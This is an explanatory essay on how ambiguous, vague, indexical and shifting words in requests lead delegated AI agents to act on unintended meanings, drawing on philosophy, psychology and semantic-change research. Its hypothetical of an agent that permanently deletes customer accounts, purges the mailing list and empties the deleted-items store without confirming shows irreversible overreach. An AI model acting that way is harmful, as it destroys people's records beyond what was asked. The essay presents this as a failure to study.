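# Semantic ambiguity in user requests: how the same words come to mean different things, and how a delegated agent can act on the intended meaning

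## What a request says and what the person wants

A request is semantically ambiguous, in the broad sense, when people can understand its words in more than one way and these understandings lead to different results. Philosophers and linguists have long studied this problem in human conversation. It is now also an engineering problem, because people give instructions to delegated agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, often taking many steps between checks. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A reading is one way of understanding the principal's request that leads to a particular outcome, and the intended outcome is the result the principal wanted when making the request.

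Ana and Ben both manage customer records, and each tells an agent, "Clean up the old customer accounts." Ana wants the agent to move closed accounts from the live system to an archive, where a colleague can still restore them. Ben wants it to permanently delete accounts that nobody has used for a long time.

The two end states differ in which accounts the agent touches as well as in what it does to them. A regular buyer who closed her account last week falls in Ana's set and probably not in Ben's. Someone who last logged in three years ago but never closed the account falls only in Ben's. Confusing the two requests is therefore much worse for Ana, because the agent would destroy the records of people who are still her customers. Ben would only be left with some accounts he wanted gone, and he could ask again.

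### Five ways to leave an outcome open

"Clean up" is ambiguous because it can mean "put in order" or "get rid of". Some philosophers, including Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, call a word ambiguous only when its meanings are unrelated, as with the "bat" that flies and the "bat" that hits a ball. The senses of "clean up" are related, but the looser notion is more useful for an agent because archiving and deleting are different acts. Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", either Frank or the boy has the briefcase. The request "Email the customers with the new price list" is ambiguous in the same way.

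"Old" is vague, meaning that it has a single sense with an unclear boundary. An account untouched for ten years is old and one opened yesterday is not, but English has no rule for one untouched for fourteen months. People draw the line in different places, and researchers have measured how much they differ. The boundary also depends on what the speaker is comparing with. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall for his age but short for a human being. Similarly, a year without a login may make an account old at a grocery delivery service but not at a firm that prepares annual tax returns. "Old" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "former", as in "my old school". Ana has something close to this second sense in mind, and an agent can't capture it by choosing a cut-off in months.

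A request is underspecified when it and its context lack information that the outcome depends on. For example, the company may keep customer accounts in a live database, a reporting copy and a mailing system, and Ana's request doesn't say which she means. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of interactive AI systems from 198 papers, distinguishes missing details by why they are missing. The name of the archive folder is underconstrained because Ana doesn't care what it is, so the agent can pick any sensible name. The choice of database is underexpressed because Ana knows she means the live one but didn't say so, and the agent can look this up or ask her. The handling of closed accounts with an unpaid invoice is indeterminate. Ana would object to some ways of handling them if she saw the options, but she has never thought about it, so she doesn't yet have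 an answer for the agent to discover.

Some words refer to different things on different occasions. In the request "Send the latest figures to my team", "my team" means different people when Ana says it than when Ben does, and "the latest figures" means different figures in March than in April. Philosophers call words such as "my", "today" and "current" indexicals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry distinguishes them from ambiguous words because an ambiguous word such as "bat" has a short, fixed list of meanings, while "you" has one meaning but can refer to practically anyone. A dictionary can therefore list the possible meanings of "bat" but can't identify who is on Ana's team.

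Finally, the principal may not mention the purpose. Suppose Ana wants shorter lists for her sales staff and Ben wants the company to hold less personal data. Knowing this would let the agent fill in several details missing from their requests. Archiving would serve Ana as well as deletion, but it would not help Ben, because the company would still hold the data.

### A fixed rule and what it picks out

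The standard account of context-dependent words comes from the philosopher David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989), which distinguishes two things that people call meaning. An expression's character is the rule that convention attaches to it; for "I", the rule is that it refers to the speaker or writer. Its content is what it contributes on a given occasion. Formally, character is a function from contexts to contents, and content is a function from circumstances to extensions, where an extension is what the expression applies to.

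By rule, "my team" means the team of whoever is speaking. In a context where Ana is speaking, the content is Ana's team. The facts on a particular day then determine who is on that team, for example a list of seven people. When Ben says "my team", the same rule leads to a different list. Ana's own list changes when somebody joins her team.

So knowing the rule is only part of understanding the request. If Ben forwards Ana's message to the agent, the agent still needs to know whether "my" refers to Ana or Ben. Words like "yesterday" raise the same problem. Kaplan's *On the Logic of Demonstratives* gives the example "I was insulted yesterday", which has a different content when someone else says it or when the same person says it on another day.

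An agent can look up what some of these words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher John Perry's distinction between automatic and discretionary words. "Tomorrow" is automatic because the date of the utterance settles what it refers to, whatever the speaker has in mind. "That" is discretionary because its reference depends on the speaker's intention. But even the intention may not settle the reference. For example, Ana might point at a folder on the screen and tell the agent to delete "that folder". She intends both the folder she is pointing at and the one with last year's exports, wrongly believing that they are the same. Philosophers raise cases like this as objections to theories on which intention alone fixes reference.

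### Word meaning and speaker meaning

An agent can use a clock to help interpret "tomorrow" and a staff list to help interpret "my team", but it can't use either to work out that "clean up" means "archive". For that, it needs the distinction Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957) between the standard meaning of a sign and what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion.

Grice's analysis is, roughly, that people mean something by their words or gestures when they intend them to have an effect on a hearer, and intend the hearer's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. In one of his examples, Grice wants a greedy man to leave the room. If he throws a pound note out of the window, the man will chase it whether or not he recognises Grice's intention, so Grice has meant nothing by the throw. If he points to the door instead, the gesture works only if the man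 recognises what Grice wants. A typed request to an agent works like the pointing, so part of the agent's job is to work out an intention that the words indicate but don't fully describe.

Grice also described how people work out which meaning a speaker intends. They assume the speaker means what people normally mean by an expression, unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. When two meanings are possible, they look for the one that fits what else the speaker is saying and doing, or that serves an obvious purpose of the speaker's. For example, if a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, they can rule out a bicycle pump because it wouldn't help put the fire out. If an agent finds Ana's message in a thread about sales lists, the thread is the same kind of evidence.

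But that evidence is about her purpose, which Grice distinguished from meaning. If a speaker intends one effect and hopes it will lead to another, only the first is part of what the speaker means. Ben means that the agent should delete inactive accounts. His wish for the company to hold less personal data is a reason to think he means that, but an agent that also deleted other personal data to fulfil that wish would be doing something he never asked for.

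Hearers can also ask the speaker what they meant. Grice noticed that in a few very difficult cases, such as a philosopher explaining an obscure passage, the answer is more a decision about how to take the words than a memory of what the speaker meant. This may happen more often with requests than he supposed. If Ana is asked about the unpaid invoices, she will probably decide on the spot what her request means.

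How far a speaker's intention can determine what her words mean is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give intention a great deal of weight. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, and her listeners naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still expect most people to judge that what she said is false. But they also hold that Sita cannot say "There is something in the boot" to Canadians in Toronto and mean the storage space of a car, because she has no reason to think they could recognise her intention. By that standard, Ana can mean "archive" by "clean up" if her hearer has some way of telling. Whether her meaning should always prevail when the hearer has no way of telling is a separate dispute.

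### Common ground

A hearer works out what a speaker means mostly from common ground, the things they both take for granted and know that they both take for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but it isn't common ground between them because neither knows that the other has it. It would be if she had emailed them jointly.

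In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) distinguishes communal from personal common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, as paediatricians share a vocabulary with paediatricians they have never met. Personal common ground comes from shared experiences. Ana could rely on either with a colleague. Perhaps everybody in her department calls a closed account an "old account", or perhaps she and the colleague did the same job together last spring. Clark thinks chatbots can build little of either kind with people, because they have no biographies and the only community they share with their users is that of English speakers.

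An agent with a record of earlier jobs and access to the company's files is better placed than that. But an agent that has read last spring's emails without Ana's knowledge is in Barney's position, because it has the right information but she doesn't know she can count on it. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in the journal Discourse Processes, criticizes experimenters for often crediting common ground with effects that a simpler theory would explain. On this view, a sound experiment has to hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common. If having the information accounts for most of the effect, the spring emails will help the agent whether or not Ana knows it has them.

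### Why an agent is not a conversation partner

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people in conversation check understanding as they go, rather than relying on getting the meaning right the first time. Speaker and hearer keep checking until both believe that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes. Much of the evidence of understanding comes from what the hearer does next. Clark and Brennan quote a comic exchange in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get a hold of him, and he replies that he doesn't know, he is very ticklish. She sees the misunderstanding at once and corrects it by asking where he lives.

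Suppose an agent receives Ana's request and interprets it Ben's way. It finds the customer database, deletes every account with no login in twelve months, removes the same people from the mailing system so that the two match, and empties the deleted-items store to free space. Then it reports that the clean-up is complete. A colleague would first have said, "So, the ones nobody's logged into?" and Ana would have said no. The agent gives her no chance to correct the misunderstanding until it has finished.

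Ram and colleagues describe the change in software that makes this possible: people used to specify a procedure step by step, but increasingly they state an outcome and leave the means to the system. The agent therefore makes more choices that the principal doesn't see, and each one builds on its initial reading of the request. Clark and Brennan had already noted that a failure to understand one utterance tends to undermine the next, and that correcting someone else's misunderstanding becomes very difficult when the two sides are not communicating live. They had letters and email in mind, where a misunderstanding usually leads to more correspondence, whereas in Ana's case it leads to the loss of her customer records.

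### "Do What I Mean"

Programmers met a small version of this problem decades ago. *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) set out a plan to automate the chores around writing programs, such as repairing syntax errors and undoing changes. Warren Teitelman also wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which tried to work out what a user had intended by a faulty command and became part of Interlisp, a programming system for the Lisp language. DWIM inferred a speaker's meaning, in a modest way, from what was normal for that speaker. When a user misspelled a function's name, it searched a list of functions that user often used and looked for the closest match, according to the Interlisp manual in the archive of the research centre Xerox PARC.

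The designers also had to decide when the program should ask the user before making a correction. The Xerox PARC manual also describes a cautious mode, in which DWIM asked for approval first, and a trusting mode, in which it made most corrections automatically. Cautious mode was the default. But when the user typed a command for immediate execution, DWIM behaved as if it were in trusting mode, except for certain kinds of correction that always needed approval. It told the user what it had done, but by then the corrected command might already have deleted something.

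The columnist in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* remembers that typing "DWIM" after an error worked a surprising fraction of the time, and calls the command a microcosm of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. But Teitelman had fitted DWIM to his own typing mistakes, and the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, records that it often handled other people's badly. In an incident the entry calls notorious, a programmer at Xerox PARC typed "delete *$" to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There happened to be none. A correct command with nothing to act on is easy to confuse with a mistyped one, and DWIM assumed the programmer meant "delete *", which covers every file.

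DWIM still had one advantage over Ana's agent, because an error usually showed that something needed interpreting. Ana's agent may get no such signal, since it can carry out "Clean up the old customer accounts" without an error whether it archives the accounts, as Ana wants, or deletes them, as Ben wants.

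## Why the same words mean different things to different people

Ana and Ben would probably each be surprised by what the other means by "Clean up the old customer accounts". Psychologists have measured how often people differ over ordinary words and how well they anticipate these differences. People vary widely in what they associate with a word, but it is less clear how much they vary in what they apply it to. What they apply it to matters more to an agent because it determines which accounts the agent acts on.

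### Counting concepts of a finch

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in the population. For their first experiment, they recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person got one target word, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for every pair of the nine other animals on the list. Everyone answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

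People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people averaged only 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the words, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But 33% can't be the rate at which pairs of people agree. If a share p of people choose the penguin over the whale, two random people give the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The figures must measure something else, which makes it hard to compare the 50% with the 88%.

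The better evidence comes from a statistical model that sorts people into clusters according to their answers. It is called a Chinese restaurant process because it treats clusters as tables that people join as they enter a restaurant one at a time. In the version that Marti and colleagues used, once n people are seated, the next person joins a table of x people with probability x/(n + 1) and starts a new table with probability 1/(n + 1). This favors a few large clusters, but a cluster fits the data badly if its members answer differently. Marti and colleagues set the model's tolerance so that two members of a cluster would agree on a question 88% of the time, which is how often people agreed with themselves. Roughly, then, two people count as having different concepts only if they differ by more than one person's ordinary inconsistency.

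With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more exist outside the sample, Marti and colleagues used ecologists' method for counting species. If many clusters contain only one person, there are probably more clusters that the sample missed. For some words, this raised the estimate to about 50.

The chance that two random people share a cluster is more useful than the number of clusters, which would matter little if nearly everybody belonged to the same one. That chance was about 14–70% for animals, depending on the animal, and 13–33% for politicians. Marti and colleagues think these figures are probably too high, since 36 questions can't reveal every difference.

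A second experiment gave similar results with a different task. A thousand people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model found 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

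People were also poor at guessing how many others agreed with them, and tended to say about two-thirds almost regardless of the true number. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most believed they were in the majority, and their guesses rose only when more than about 80% of people agreed. If the same is true of requests, people with an unusual reading won't explain themselves any more carefully than people with a common one. Ana, for example, might not think to add "archive them, don't delete them", even if most people would have meant something else by the same words.

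### Do different concepts lead to different outcomes?

Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still call exactly the same birds finches. The politicians are a clearer example, because their names produced more clusters than the animals did, even though a name like "Richard Nixon" refers to one man whatever people think of him. If a historian asks an agent to collect every letter signed by Richard Nixon, these differences won't change which letters it collects.

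Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (2016), tested whether people who agree about what defines a category also agree about which examples are typical of it. They asked students to rate how typical various items were of a category, such as sport, and how important various features were for belonging to it. Each student's ratings of both kinds were fairly stable when repeated a week or so later. But across five samples, agreement between two students about the features did not predict whether they agreed about the examples.

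Typicality is only an indirect measure of how people apply a word, since someone can consider archery an untypical sport and still call it a sport. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) describes two later attempts to find the missing correlation. In the first, students did both tasks for one category before moving on to the next, and there was a weak correlation of 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 between different categories. Oddly, telling students to base one judgement on the other reduced the correlation for sports to 0.03.

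In the other attempt, Djalal et al. (2018) used a task closer to what an agent does. People listed a category's properties in their own words and clicked on the pictures that belonged to it. Comparing pairs of people again showed almost no relationship between the properties they listed and the pictures they chose. But the properties a person listed predicted that person's own choices better than they predicted other people's. Hampton thinks the most likely explanation is that the earlier method wasn't sensitive enough. This evidence suggests that people who understand a word differently also apply it somewhat differently, but the effect is small enough that several careful experiments missed it.

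It is therefore better to ask people directly what a word applies to. Hampton and Passanisi describe an experiment by Verheyen and Storms in which people decided which activities counted as sports. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and another group did the reverse. If members of both groups told an agent to cancel all their sports subscriptions, some could lose a chess magazine they wanted to keep or others could go on paying for one they didn't want, depending on whether the agent counted chess as a sport.

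Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, took the same direct approach with 104 people. They asked, for example, whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether killing a murderer is justice or injustice. They estimated that each word had about five versions of its meaning, and people again overestimated how many others would agree with them. But the researchers chose borderline cases to bring out as much disagreement as possible, so their result is closer to the most people might differ over these words than to how much they usually do.

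A real request usually covers clear cases as well as borderline ones. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues compared the two in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), using cartoon faces. In the study, 253 people adjusted the faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and 684 others rated the emotions in them. The raters disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or a negative emotion. But they disagreed more about how happy the clearly happy faces were than about how happy the ambiguous ones were. They agreed more about how sad the happy faces were than about how happy they were. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not than on what it is.

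The participants rated faces on a sliding scale, so two people could rate a face differently and still both call it happy. If the pattern carries over to customer records, though, Ana and Ben would readily agree that an account somebody opened last month and uses every day is not old, and would have more trouble agreeing on which accounts are old.

### Words people use in instructions

Words for probability are closer to office requests than finches and cartoon faces are, because people often use these words to say when something should happen, as in "Tell me if a customer is likely to leave."

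In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, later used the episode to introduce the problem of such phrases in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. According to a later chapter, also titled *Words of estimative probability*, Kent took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%, but when he asked colleagues on the Board of National Estimates about the same sentence, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. An agent told to report any "serious possibility" of losing a customer would send far more warnings with a threshold of 20% than with one of 80%.

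A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other probability words.

In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously chose in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people preferred the same word with a probability below 0.20. A program that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80–90% of the time in many common situations.

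Language models have largely removed that difficulty, because they recognise most synonyms. But people also use the same word for different functions, and that problem remains. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites research on computer interfaces in which agreement about which function a word named was only 0.15. The people in such studies had little context, so agreement about a full request in a working office is probably higher. However, "clean up" is the sort of verb they disagreed about.

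People who differ this much can still understand each other because, Kabbach and Herbelot argue, conversation often needs only compatible concepts, not shared ones. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one person has only ever met tiny dogs and another only large working dogs. The two can ask each other whether they like dogs, and say that they have one at home, without noticing that they imagine very different animals. Ana and Ben could likewise complain about "the old accounts" in meetings for years and find out that they meant different things only when somebody acted on the words.

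### Whether practice brings users together

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) looked at whether people who use the same AI system gradually learn the same way of talking to it. They studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. They took the first message of each session and separated what the user wanted from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". They then used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, to calculate how similar any two pieces were.

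Individual users quickly settled into habits of wording. Among the more regular users, the number of tasks kept growing, while the number of wordings levelled off at between two and four within about five sessions. The curves Zhu and colleagues fitted to the data give about 14 kinds of task by the twentieth session, but only three or four kinds of wording. Early choices tended to last. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in about 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

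But different users' wordings didn't become more alike with experience. The average distance between two users' wordings was about 0.156, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance between one user's successive wordings was smaller, at 0.08 to 0.11, and fell with experience.

This evidence covers only how people phrase requests. Two people can want the same thing and phrase it differently, or, like Ana and Ben, use the same words and want different things. The conversations also date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people may talk differently to agents that carry out long tasks. Still, there is no evidence in the logs that practice alone will create a common language for requests. Each person's consistent habits are more promising, since an agent might be able to learn them.

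### What a word points to

The experiments show that people's concepts differ, but not why they overlap as much as they do. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), has proposed two ideas that help explain the overlap.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they can't observe directly. A person's eyes receive light, and from it the person infers that there are trees, cars and happy friends. Statisticians call these inferred quantities latent variables. Wentworth argues that what people want depends on the latent variables in their own model of the world. They also want the real thing, so someone who wants other people to be happy is not satisfied if they only look happy. To help such a person, an AI has to work out what in the world, if anything, the variables in that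 person's model correspond to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because the variables seem, to the person who has them, to point to real things.

Ben's request has this structure. He thinks of inactive accounts as belonging to customers who have stopped dealing with the company. The database has no column for that. It has login dates, but a customer who always orders by phone may not have logged in for years. Ana similarly thinks of closed accounts as belonging to people who have left, but an automatic fraud check may have closed the account of someone who wants to stay.

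Sometimes the variable has nothing to refer to. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, and it is unclear what an AI should do about this if ghosts don't exist. Similarly, a principal might ask an agent to keep each customer's "main account" when the company has never marked any account as the main one. If the agent relies on the principal's understanding of the database, it will act on the principal's mistakes, but the agent's own more accurate understanding may not include anything that matches the request.

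Asking people to approve the result doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person may give a high rank to a world where a genocide is taking place, because none of the pictures shows it. Similarly, Ben could approve a neat new customer list without noticing that the people who order by phone are missing.

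Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more optimistic. The hypothesis is that most details of an object have no effect on anything far away from it, and that a short summary captures the few that do. Different minds that try to predict the same world should therefore tend to arrive at the same summaries, which are our familiar concepts. *The Pointers Problem* already contains the basic idea. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and learning about one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that pattern, but it would have no such reason to arrive at the idea of a ghost.

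For everyday words such as "tree" or "invoice", the hypothesis predicts that people will mostly pick out the same things, even if they associate different ideas with them. It gives less reason to expect agreement on borderline cases, because the world may have no sharp boundary there. Agreement is also harder to predict for value-laden words such as "fair", "important" or "appropriate". If the meaning of such a word partly depends on what the speaker cares about, two people who know all the same facts can still apply it differently.

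The pointers problem implies that more information about the accounts won't always settle what somebody wants done with them, because the missing fact may be about that person's model. This can happen with an everyday word, as it does with Ben's "inactive". It should be more common with value-laden words if people's models differ more on the things those words describe. The pointers problem doesn't predict how often people will disagree.

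The experiments fit these predictions only loosely. In the 2023 study, people were more likely to share a concept of an animal than of a politician, as one would expect if finches form a natural pattern and opinions about politicians do not. But in 2019, Martí and colleagues found about five versions of a word's meaning, both for common words like "day" and for political ones like "justice". Their choice of borderline cases may explain this, since the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts little about whether dusk belongs to the day or the night. A better test would compare how far people agree about clear cases of "day" and clear cases of "justice", but neither study made that comparison.

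Ana and Ben's request contains both sorts of words. The company's software largely determines what a customer account is, but whether the accounts are "clean" depends on what someone wants them for.

### Why one default is not enough

Suppose that 60% of users mean one thing by a request, 30% mean another and 10% mean a third. If a developer builds an agent to always act on the most common reading, it can serve at most 60% of them, however well it carries out the task.

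The chance that two random users mean the same thing is lower still:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

The 0.46 is also the average share of users that developers would suit if they built in their own reading, assuming they resemble their users. Six times out of ten they would choose the reading that suits 60% of people, and otherwise one that suits 30% or 10%. If they are like the people in Marti and colleagues' experiment, they would expect about two-thirds of users to agree with them.

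The problem grows when a request contains several such expressions. If it contains three, each split 60/30/10 independently of the others, the most common reading of the whole request would be right for only about 22% of users (0.6³). The splits are probably not independent, though. Someone who means "delete" by "clean up" may be more likely to mean "inactive" by "old", as Ben does. If so, the figure would be higher.

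Averaging users' different readings of a request can be worse than choosing one. Suppose half of an agent's users mean about 50 words when they ask for a "short" summary and the other half mean about 200. The average is 125 words, which is 75 too long for the first half and 75 too short for the second. If users accept a summary within 30 words of the length they meant, a default of 125 satisfies nobody, while a default of either 50 or 200 satisfies half.

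A developer who compares defaults by their mean squared error could easily choose a length that suits nobody. Suppose half the users want 50 words and half want 200. A default of 125 words is off by 75 for everyone, so its mean squared error is 75², or 5,625. A default of 50 words has no error for half the users and a squared error of 150² for the other half, which averages 11,250. The 125-word default therefore looks twice as good, even though the 50-word default gives half the users exactly what they want. The average would be a sensible choice if most users wanted about 125 words, so the developer has to look at how the preferences are spread as well as their mean.

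Archiving and deleting don't even have a midpoint. An agent that archived half the accounts and deleted the rest would destroy records Ana needs and keep personal data Ben wants deleted.

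## How the meaning of a request changes over time

An agent that has learned exactly what Ana means by "Clean up the old customer accounts" can still get the request wrong a year later. Suppose it archived the closed accounts the first time, as she wanted. When she sends the same message again, the right result may be different, for several unrelated reasons.

### Ana's request a year later

Ana's colleagues may have begun to use the words differently. Say the company bought a competitor in the spring, and everyone now calls the accounts from the competitor's system "the old accounts". Ana has picked up the habit, so she means those accounts. Linguists call this semantic change, a shift over time in what a word means to a community or a person.

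Ana's own standard may also change while everyone else's stays the same. After restoring accounts for a dozen customers who came back within weeks, she might start to consider a closed account old only when its owner has been gone for three months.

The meaning of a request can also stay the same while the things it refers to change. "The latest report" refers to a different report once a new one comes out. Similarly, Ana still means closed accounts, but more customers have closed theirs since last year. An agent that searches the database again will find the right customers. One that reuses last year's list will miss everyone who has left since, and may archive customers who have come back.

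Finally, the company may have replaced the AI model that the agent runs on. Even if Ana, her colleagues and the database haven't changed, the old model may have treated "clean up" as "archive" while the new one treats it as "delete". Ana has no reason to reword a request that worked last time.

All four differ from a plain change of mind. Suppose the sales team plans to write to former customers, so Ana now wants closed accounts to stay in the live system. She wouldn't send the request again, because the words still mean to her what they meant last year. One way to tell the difference is to ask her about last year's job. If she has only changed her mind, she will say the accounts the agent archived were old, but if her standard for "old" has changed, she will say some of them weren't. The distinction isn't always clear. If she now wants closed accounts deleted and still calls that "cleaning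 up", she has changed both what she wants and what she means by the words.

To tell which of these has happened, an agent needs evidence from outside the request, such as colleagues' recent messages, Ana's corrections, the database and the record of when each model ran.

### Measuring change in a community

When a community's usage changes, its writing changes too, and linguists can measure that. They collect text from two periods and train a program to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words appear near it. Words that appear in similar company get similar vectors. Training leaves each period's vectors turned at an arbitrary angle, so researchers usually rotate one set until the vocabulary as a whole lines up with the other as closely as possible. They then calculate how far apart a word's two vectors, a and b, still point:

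cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A simplified vector for "remote" might have only two numbers, one for how strongly it goes with words about faraway places and one for how strongly it goes with words about jobs. In this invented example, the vector is (12, 5) in 2015 and (5, 12) in 2021. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 × 5 + 5 × 12 = 120. Each vector has length 13, since 12² + 5² = 169 = 13². The cosine is therefore 120/169, or about 0.71, and the distance is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A word that appeared with exactly the same words as before would have a distance of 0. Real vectors have a hundred numbers or more, and none of those numbers has such a clear label.

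Some of that distance is noise, because even two random halves of the text from one period give slightly different vectors. *AETAS* (Wang, 2025), a study of records from the Old Bailey criminal court in London, measures the distance between such halves in each period and subtracts the average. If the halves differed by 0.10 in the first period and 0.14 in the second, the average would be 0.12, and the 0.29 for "remote" would fall to 0.17.

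In the court records, the distance between the 1750s and 1850s uses of "justice" was 0.565, before any subtraction. For "transportation", the punishment of sending convicts overseas, it was 0.533. Both words changed more than nearly all of the 500 common words Wang used for comparison. Early speakers wanted someone "brought to justice", while in later records the word was usually a judge's title, as in "Mr. Justice Bray". A title came before "justice" in 0.7% of its uses in the 1750s and in more than three-quarters a century later. When Wang removed the titled uses, the distance for "justice" was still 0.51.

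These figures are uncertain. Wang also shuffled the dates of the texts and repeated the calculation, and none of the changes found with the real dates was significantly larger than those found with shuffled dates. Training the vectors differently cut the figure for "transportation" to 0.14. That word appeared only 62 times in the 1850s, which is very little data for calculating a vector.

Most instructions are in use for much less than a century, but the way people use a word can change in about a decade. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, compared web pages from 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024 onwards. In the first period, the closest words to "AI" were almost all about characters in video games. By 2020–2021 they were about chatbots, robots and driverless vehicles, and by 2024 about ChatGPT and "generative AI". The Spanish and Russian equivalents changed in much the same way.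 The researchers also compared four English words by a second method, and "AI" changed most, while the legal terms "legislative" and "jurisdiction" changed least. They dated each page by when a web crawler saved it, so the 2024 pages include some much older writing, which probably makes the changes look smaller than they were.

Within a decade, the contexts in which people use one word can change greatly while those of another barely change. Suppose the head of a games studio told an agent in 2014, "Send me every complaint about the AI," meaning the computer-controlled characters. The same instruction today would also return complaints about the studio's customer service chatbot.

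It is less clear that the meaning of "AI" changed. Someone who used it in 2012 for any machine that acts intelligently would have readily applied it to ChatGPT, which would be a new example of what the word already meant to them. Vectors record only which words appear together, so they can't distinguish a new meaning from new things to talk about. The experiments on finches and fish had a similar problem, because people's associations with a word didn't reliably predict what they applied it to.

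Researchers mostly test their methods on SemEval-2020 Task 1, a benchmark of 156 words in English, German, Swedish and Latin. Human annotators judged how closely pairs of uses were related, and the organisers grouped the uses into senses. A program has to predict whether each word gained or lost a sense between two periods, and how much the relative frequencies of its senses changed. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benchmark misses gradual change, because senses rarely have sharp boundaries. The annotators' agreement was only about 0.52 to 0.60 in the three modern languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The official answers also count the German word "Seminar" as unchanged, although Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to the courses taught there.

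The texts contain many errors. Phan-Tat and colleagues counted 212 scanning mistakes in the first hundred lines of the older Swedish text. In the English text, the organisers' software had turned "landing" in "without landing" into the noun "land". Phan-Tat and colleagues still consider the benchmark useful as a partial test. For requests, the narrow definition of change may be a bigger problem than the scanning. If Ana's whole department moved from counting every closed account as old to counting only those closed for three months, the agent would have to archive different accounts, even though "old" would have neither gained nor lost a sense.

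### A change by decree

Words usually change meaning without anyone deciding that they should, but on September 29, 2026, President Trump tried to change one by executive order. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers what a federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

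The technology and its legal definition therefore stayed the same, and only the name changed. But Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the new name an existing term of art, and according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If an official asks an agent to list every super intelligence system the office uses, the list could include a spam filter under the order's definition but might be empty under the older one.

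The date of a document matters too, because the order applies only to new material. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants still refer to "AI", so an agent that searched an agency's files for "Super Intelligence" alone would miss almost everything from before October 2026. The definition may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one for Congress. If Congress adopted a different definition, the same name would cover different systems.

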